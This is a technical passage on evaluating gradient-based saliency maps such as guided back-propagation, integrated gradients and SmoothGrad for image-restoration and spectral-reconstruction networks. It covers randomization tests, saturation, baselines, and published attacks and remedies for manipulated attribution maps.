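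An identity path can make even a perfect attribution method appear to fail a randomization test. For example, randomizing the weights of the earlier restoration network, y = x + c(x), might change the correction's derivatives from 0.05 to −0.03 at the explained pixel and from 0.02 to −0.01 at each of its eight neighbours.

| | Centre | Each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Full map, trained | 1.05 | 0.02 |
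| Full map, random | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| Correction only, trained | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Correction only, random | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The two full maps have a cosine similarity of 0.997, while the maps of the correction alone have a similarity of −0.996. What the network learned has almost completely reversed, but the full maps barely change because the 1 from the identity path dominates them. The comparison should therefore use the correction alone or, for a skip between internal layers, a backward pass with the skip blocked. Binder and colleagues similarly suggest leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Lucatelli and colleagues reduce a related display problem by scaling each map to its largest value outside the target point.

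The comparison should also cover only the output pixel's receptive field. Both maps are zero outside it, and the SSIM of two blank areas is 1. If the receptive field is 41 by 41 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, the average SSIM is about 0.99 even if the two maps have nothing in common inside it.

The comparison maps need the same centre-weighted window as a random network's GBP map. Without it, an edge map would cover the whole photograph and look different even from a GBP map that only copied the edges.

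| Comparison map | What a close match with the trained network's GBP map suggests |
|---|---|
| GBP map of a fully random network | Training has little effect on the map. |
| Input image times the window | The map mostly copies the photograph. |
| Edge-filtered image times the window | The map mostly shows nearby edges. |
| GBP map for another band at the same pixel | The map doesn't separate the bands. |

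None of these matches is conclusive by itself, because a sharpening network may depend on nearby edges. The plain gradient map of the same network can help settle such cases.

### Mismatching the input and target images

The direct equivalent of shuffling labels is to pair each photograph with the target image of another scene. But a classifier has to memorise only one label per photograph, while a spectral network may have to memorise eight million values. If it can't, training on squared error pushes its output towards the average of all target images, whatever the input. Its gradient map will then be almost blank, and the difference from the original map will be of little use for judging the saliency method. Training on a few small patches makes memorisation easier, and the training error shows whether it has worked.

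Unlike shuffling, shifting every target image by the same distance gives a known correct answer without any memorisation. Suppose a network learns to reproduce greyscale photographs, but every target is shifted ten pixels to the right. Each output pixel must then copy the input pixel ten places to its left, which a network with a receptive field 41 pixels wide can learn. The bright spot in a correct saliency map then lies ten pixels to the left of the output pixel, while a random network's map stays centred on that pixel on average.

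It also shows how GBP could go wrong in a network with an identity path. To copy the shifted pixel, the network must cancel the unshifted one that the path adds. For pixel values that are zero or positive, it could do so with

yᵢ = xᵢ − ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ₋₁₀)

The output equals xᵢ₋₁₀, and where both pixels are above zero, the gradient is 0 at the centre and 1 ten pixels to the left. GBP blocks the negative signal at the first ReLU but keeps the identity path, so its map shows 1 at both pixels. This map would pass the weight test if the random networks' maps lacked the left spot, even though the centre pixel it highlights has no effect on the output.

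## Weaknesses shared by gradient-based attribution, and the remedies tried

The plain gradient passes the randomization tests, but it can be zero at a pixel that strongly affected the output, and it can differ greatly between two photographs that look the same. Guided back-propagation (GBP) has both faults. Most remedies average gradients over several inputs, so the result depends on which inputs the user chooses.

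### Saturation

Take a network with one input and one ReLU:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that gradients break a rule they consider essential. If an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature should get a non-zero attribution. Their example is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises y from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the ReLU is inactive for x above 1.

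GBP breaks the rule over a wider range. At x = 0.5 the gradient is correctly 1, but GBP returns zero there and at every other x, because the ReLU's output weight of −1 causes GBP to block the signal.

The function in the example equals the smaller of x and 1, and software often uses it to clip an output image to the valid range. If a network predicts 1.2 for a pixel and the last step clips it to 1, the whole map for that pixel is blank. Placing the seed before the clipping step solves this, as it does for a final ReLU, but it doesn't help when units inside the network saturate. In an attention layer, for example, a position with a weight of 0.999 supplies nearly all of the output. The derivative of that weight with respect to its own score is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, so the map hardly shows why that position has such a high weight.

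### Integrated gradients and the baseline

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is integrated gradients, the path-averaging method from the randomization tests. For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of input value j is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

In the example with a baseline of 0, the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in y. With several inputs, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points and recommend checking that the attributions add up to within about 5% of this difference.

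The attribution depends on the baseline. In the example, it is 0 with a baseline of 1 and 2 with a baseline of −1. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, because it contains no objects and its score is near zero. A black photograph is a less natural baseline for a network that estimates light, because black is a real measurement with its own correct output.

In some of these networks, integrated gradients with a black baseline is also no better than multiplying the gradient by the input. If the output always scales with the exposure, dimming the photograph doesn't change the gradient, so the gradient is the same all along the path from black. The two methods then give the same result, but integrated gradients needs more passes to compute it.

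Even with the same baseline, attribution methods can divide the output among the inputs differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which raises the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders, assigns 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

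Substituting GBP maps for the gradients in the integral doesn't combine the advantages of both methods. In the saturation example, every guided map on the path is zero, so the total is also zero. Integrated gradients also produces attributions that depend only on the function, not on how a network implements it, a property that *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists as its first axiom. GBP lacks this property, since the two toy-camera networks had the same output but different guided maps.

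### Local attribution maps for super-resolution

The best-developed version of integrated gradients for image-to-image networks is in Gu and Dong's *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* (2020). Super-resolution networks turn a small photograph into a larger, more detailed one. An output pixel's brightness depends mostly on the brightness of the input at the same place, which Gu and Dong consider uninformative. They therefore explain how much local detail the network produces in a small patch of the output, using a detector that adds up the sizes of the brightness gradients within the patch. It adds sizes because signed differences between neighbouring pixels would cancel everywhere except at the patch's border.

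The baseline is a blurred copy of the input. A black baseline would be a poor one here, because dimming a photograph weakens its edges without removing them. The path also differs from the usual straight line, whose intermediate images don't look like natural photographs. If ω(σ) is a Gaussian blur of width σ and ⊗ stands for convolution, the path is

γ(α) = ω(σ − ασ) ⊗ I

The image I is fully blurred at α = 0 and sharp at α = 1. At each of about 100 steps, the method multiplies the detector's gradient with respect to each pixel by that pixel's change during the step, then adds up the products. The printed formula subtracts the later image from the earlier one, which reverses the sign. This doesn't affect Gu and Dong's pictures, which show absolute values, but it would make the completeness check fail.

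Gu and Dong compared 48 networks that enlarge photographs four times in each direction. Eighteen came from the literature, and the other 30 were versions of two designs, FSRCNN and EDSR, with different widths and depths. They tested the networks on 150 deliberately difficult images, and the networks' results varied widely. For each image, they explained the central 16 by 16 pixels of the output.

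The diffusion index measures how many input pixels a map involves. It equals (1 − G) × 100, where G is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. G is 0 if every pixel contributes equally and close to 1 if a few pixels contribute nearly everything. If k of n pixels contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the index is 100k/n, so it can be read as a percentage of the image. The table shows five of the networks, with quality measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio.

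| Network | Receptive field | Diffusion index | Quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | 17 × 17 | 0.80 | 20.30 |
| CARN | 45 × 45 | 1.81 | 21.27 |
| EDSR | 75 × 75 | 2.98 | 20.96 |
| RRDBNet | 703 × 703 | 13.42 | 20.96 |
| SAN | Whole image | 18.64 | 22.55 |

Across all 48 networks, the logarithm of the diffusion index correlated with quality at more than 0.8. Gu and Dong conclude that networks which use more pixels reconstruct better. But in the table, RRDBNet has more than four times the diffusion index of EDSR and the same quality, and CARN has a lower index than both and better quality. A deeper network can also use more pixels and reconstruct better for separate reasons, so the correlation doesn't show that the distant pixels caused the improvement. In one example, SAN and another network, DRLN, drew on a wide area and still produced the wrong texture. A more direct test would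 be to blur only the distant pixels that the map highlights and rerun the network.

The maps spread widely over regular stripes and grids, such as the windows of a skyscraper, and stayed narrow for people and animals. This is plausible, because a repeated pattern shows the same detail several times. However, the method itself favours textured areas. Blurring doesn't change a uniform area, so its pixels stay constant along the path and get an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on them.

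That would be a serious fault in spectral reconstruction, where the colour of a uniform area may be the most important information in the photograph. A grey baseline of the same brightness would be better for examining the use of colour, and the detector could be a band or the ratio of two bands. The diffusion index also does not account for distance, so a hundred pixels next to the patch count as much as a hundred at the far side of the image. Finding out how far context reaches would require measuring the distances separately.

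Gu and Dong reject GBP for this work in a single sentence, saying it is not valid for the residual networks common in super-resolution. GBP does run on these networks, but with the weaker rectification described earlier.

### SmoothGrad and what averaging hides

Gradient maps usually look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They moved one photograph along a line so short that its two ends looked identical, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably on the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the photograph n times and average the maps:

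(1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Here M(x) is the map for input x. In the SmoothGrad experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel value range gave the best pictures, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. GBP maps also looked more coherent with SmoothGrad. GBP alone gave the sharpest maps but often failed on uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. GBP was also the worst at separating two objects in the same photograph. All of these judgements were made by eye.

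Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckle might accurately describe the network, in which case averaging removes real information. A network would need a derivative of about 25 to separate the two peppers by their blue values alone. Suppose it has this derivative only in the narrow interval between those values and doesn't respond to blue elsewhere. If the photograph's blue value lies in that interval and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged derivative is only about 0.8. The average correctly describes the response to changes of about 0.1, but it hides the steep response that separates the peppers.

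Effects of opposite sign can cancel out too. If the output is |x − 0.5| and x is 0.52, the derivative is 1. With the same noise, 58% of the copies have a derivative of 1 and 42% have −1, so the average is 0.16. Averaging squared derivatives would prevent the cancellation but lose the sign.

Added noise causes an additional problem in networks that restore images. A denoiser removes it, and a super-resolution network may reconstruct it as texture. Gu and Dong conclude that SmoothGrad can't explain super-resolution networks, because the added noise ruins the output. Weaker noise would damage the output less but also smooth the map less. One can at least compare the outputs for the noisy copies with the original output, and reject a noise level that substantially changes the value being explained.

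Some of the noisy copies also contain impossible values. If a pixel has a value of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, that pixel is negative in about 37% of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains after smoothing to such samples and reports a proportion as high as 12.62% in a simple experiment. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses two later variants, NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights, and FusionGrad, which combines this with SmoothGrad.

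None of these variants gives GBP values the meaning of a derivative. Averaging also can't remove the copy of the input that a GBP map may contain, because the photograph is the same in every noisy version. The number of backward passes grows in proportion to the number of noisy versions. With 50 versions, the 155,000 passes in the earlier example become 7.75 million, which would take about four and a half days at 20 passes per second.

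### Shifts that leave the function unchanged

Multiplying a gradient by the input makes the map depend on how pixel brightness is encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrate this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They made a second network that takes pixel values from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusted the constant terms in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit, but their gradient-times-input maps differ.

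The plain gradient and GBP both pass this test because their maps were identical for the two networks. The maps from the gradient multiplied by the input and from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero changed. For example, if y = 2x and x = 0.5, the gradient is 2 and its product with the input is 1. After the shift, the same pixel has the value −0.5 and the function is y = 2x + 2, so the gradient is still 2 but the product is −1.

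Integrated gradients gives the same map for each encoding if the baseline is that encoding's darkest value, because the shift then moves the input and the baseline together. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard instead of a uniform value, the checkerboard appeared in the maps. For the gradient multiplied by the input, they could calculate a shift that would make a picture they had chosen appear in the map.

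SmoothGrad behaves like the method it averages, so the shift does not affect it when it is used with plain gradients or GBP. Away from the image border, a uniform shift does not affect local attribution maps either, because blurring preserves a constant and the baseline therefore moves with the input. A checkerboard shift would change the baseline relative to the input, because blurring removes the checkerboard. Studies of image-to-image networks should state the encoding along with the baseline. If the software subtracts the average colour before running the network, a baseline of zero is that average colour, not black.

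Kindermans and colleagues point out that GBP passes only because the two networks have identical weights.

### Changing the map while keeping the output

A small change to the photograph can move the highlighted area and leave the output as it was. Consider a network that returns the larger of two pixels:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂

For pixel values of 0.50 and 0.49, the output is 0.50 and the gradient is (1, 0). Swapping the two values leaves the output at 0.50, but the gradient becomes (0, 1). A change of 0.01 in each pixel therefore moves all the saliency from the first pixel to the second. Guided back-propagation gives the same two maps.

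Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes in 512 ImageNet photographs. They altered pixels in many small steps to move the map's centre as far as possible, or to lower the values of its top pixels, while keeping the classifier's answer the same. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but not GBP. Integrated gradients was the hardest to change.

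Random changes were also damaging. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed much less. It is therefore riskier to claim that the network relies on a particular pixel than on a general area. Ordinary camera noise may have a similar effect, which one can check by photographing the same scene several times and comparing the maps.

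Ghorbani and colleagues say that the maps aren't necessarily wrong. Each gradient correctly describes the network at its own input, as both did in the two-pixel example, and the instability comes from the network. This defence doesn't apply to GBP, because its values aren't derivatives at either input.

GBP was among the six methods that Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, attacked. Instead of merely disturbing the map, they made it resemble the map of a different photograph. If h is the map, g the network's output, x the original photograph, x* the altered one and hᵗ the target map, they minimised

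‖h(x*) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x*) − g(x)‖²

The first term brings the map closer to the target, the second keeps the output constant, and γ sets the balance between them. On 100 photographs for each method, the VGG-16 classifier's maps closely matched their targets, while the median change in its output was about 0.001. One altered photograph of a dog had the map of a cat. Comparable attacks worked on three other classifiers.

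Dombrowski and colleagues explain the weakness by picturing the set of all inputs with the same output as a surface. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, and each ReLU adds a kink where the perpendicular direction changes suddenly. Their remedy replaces every ReLU, for the explanation only, with a rounded version called softplus:

(1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

A smaller β makes the kinks rounder. Per unit of distance along the surface, the direction of the gradient can provably change by at most an amount proportional to β. In the two-pixel example with β = 1, the maps become about (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), which are nearly the same.

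The proof covers the plain gradient, but in experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, softplus smoothing restored the original maps for all six methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and they prove that the two are equivalent for a one-layer network in the limit of many samples. Softplus needs only one backward pass, and it adds no noise to the photograph, which is an advantage for restoration networks. But the smoothed map explains a smoother function than the one the network computes. In the example, it correctly shows that either pixel can set the output, while the original gradient shows which one currently does.

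Neither paper attacked a network that returns an image. The attack should be harder if the attacker has to preserve the whole output. In a network that adds a correction to its input, any change to the input carries over to the output unless the correction cancels it. But keeping one output pixel constant is a much weaker requirement, and an attacker may only need the output to look the same.

Someone who controls the network can change the gradient map without altering the photograph. Suppose the training images are all grey, so the red value x₁ always equals the green value x₂. The functions y = x₁ and y = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) then give the same output for every training image, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (11, −10). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves more generally that if the data lie on a surface within the space of possible inputs, the derivatives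 at right angles to that surface can take any value. Ordinary training also leaves these derivatives undetermined, so some of the speckle in a gradient map may reflect how the network would respond to photographs that never occur.

### A limit in principle

Completeness is attractive because it accounts for every part of the output, but it doesn't guarantee an answer to the question users most often have. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) study complete and linear methods. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the attributions add up in the same way. They assume the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet. They prove that no rule for interpreting such attributions can then guarantee better results than random guessing on questions such as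 whether raising a feature would raise the output.

Two functions of one input show how this happens:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5)

The functions f and g are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method with a baseline of 0 must assign 1 to x for both. Yet raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.9. The attribution describes the difference from the baseline, so it does not show that g rises steeply at first and falls later.

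The theorem covers integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP. The same argument applies to local attribution maps, because they are also complete. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or GBP, which are not complete. In the example, the gradient correctly gives 1 for f and −1 for g. GBP gives 3 for g, because it keeps the first ReLU and blocks the second, so a method outside the theorem's scope can still give wrong attributions.

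The result concerns what integrated gradients can guarantee across a whole class of networks. The networks people train may be more regular than the worst members of that class, so integrated gradients may still do better than guessing on them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs.

### Checking a map by changing pixels

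The simplest such check is a finite difference, which involves changing an input pixel by a small step, rerunning the network and dividing the change in the output by the step. For the plain gradient, a very small step mainly checks that the software computes the gradient correctly, while a larger one shows how far the map's prediction holds. At x = 2 in the saturation example, lowering x by 0.1 has no effect, as the gradient predicts, but lowering it by 1.5 reduces the output by 0.5.

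The step can also be too small. 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart. If the step is one millionth and the derivative is 0.5, rounding the output can distort the measured change by about a tenth. Trying several steps, for instance from 0.001 to 0.1, is safer than using one.

Occlusion replaces a pixel or patch with a fixed value, often black or grey. In a linear network, replacing one pixel with zero lowers the output by the pixel's weight times its value. In other networks, the result depends on the size of the patch. Ancona and colleagues occluded the same photograph with grey squares of different sizes, and the main subject stood out only with the larger squares. Redundancy can cause this. If the output is the larger of two pixels and both equal 1, covering either one with black leaves the output unchanged, but covering both lowers it to 0.

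A more basic difficulty is that the altered photograph may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a classifier's score could drop for this reason alone. The problem is especially clear for networks that process detail. The earlier convolution, which multiplies a pixel by 2 and its two neighbours by −1, returns zero everywhere on a uniform row of 0.5. Setting one pixel to black creates an edge and changes the output there to −1, so much of the measured effect comes from the artificial edge.

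Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty in tests that change many pixels. An insertion test starts from a blurred or uniform image, restores the original pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, and measures how quickly the class probability rises. When the output is an amount of light, a rise isn't necessarily an improvement. If the original estimate is 0.3 and the blurred image gives 0.5, a good ranking should bring the output down to 0.3 quickly, so the score should measure the distance from the original estimate.

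In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid the problem of unnatural inputs. Their test removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the images and retrains the classifier. Because the new network has been trained on altered images, a loss of accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and GBP did no better than a random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad did better, one that averages the squared gradients and one that measures their variance. Kim and colleagues later applied the idea of this test to CIFAR-10.

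However, retraining tests what any network could use rather than what the original network used. An image-to-image network would probably learn to fill in missing pixels from their neighbours. Removing a pixel would then have little effect on performance, even if the original network relied on it completely. The ranking also differs for every output pixel, and retraining a network for each one is impractical.

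Smaller and more realistic changes avoid some of these problems without retraining. One can replace a patch with a similar one from elsewhere in the photograph, or change its colour by an amount that occurs within the scene. The choice of change still matters. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) warns that, for classifiers, explanations can depend on the metric used to compare the data even when performance is similar. A map should therefore come with a description of the changes used to test it.

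### Using every pixel and band of the output

One way to test a saliency map is to change an input pixel and run the network again. In a classifier, this tests the map against a single class score, while in an image-to-image network it shows the effect on every output pixel and band. If only one input value is changed, dividing the output changes by the size of the input change estimates a whole column of the Jacobian, whereas a backward pass gives one row or a weighted sum of rows.

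With a receptive field of 41 by 41 pixels and 31 bands, an input pixel away from the border can affect 52,111 output values. Changing one such pixel and rerunning the network therefore tests one entry in each of 52,111 possible maps. In a purely convolutional network, one can change 144 pixels at once, spaced like the grid of seeds described earlier. Two runs, one on the original photograph and one on the altered one, then give about 7.5 million comparisons. Computing all the corresponding maps would take far longer, so in practice one would compute maps for only a random sample of output values.

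A map for a whole region allows a quicker check. For a small enough input change, the sum of the output changes, each multiplied by its seed weight, should equal the sum of the input changes, each multiplied by its map value. In the two-input example from the explanation of GBP, raising both inputs by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.2. The gradient map (1, −3) correctly predicts 0.1 × (1 − 3) = −0.2, while the guided map (2, −2) predicts no change.

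GBP isn't meant to predict the exact size of a change, so comparing ranks is a fairer test. One can change each of a few dozen input pixels in turn, record the effect on the chosen output value, and see whether the pixels with the largest map values also had the largest effects. The sample needs to include pixels near the edge of the receptive field and pixels in uniform areas, because otherwise a map that merely copies nearby edges in the image would do well.

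Comparing the maps for different bands can help reveal whether they merely copy the photograph. For example, if raising the red value of one pixel by 0.01 raises the estimate for a band at 650 nanometres by 0.004 and lowers the estimate for a band at 450 nanometres by 0.001, faithful maps must have a positive value at that pixel for the first band and a negative value a quarter as large for the second. If the guided maps for the two bands are nearly identical, at least one of them is wrong about this pixel.
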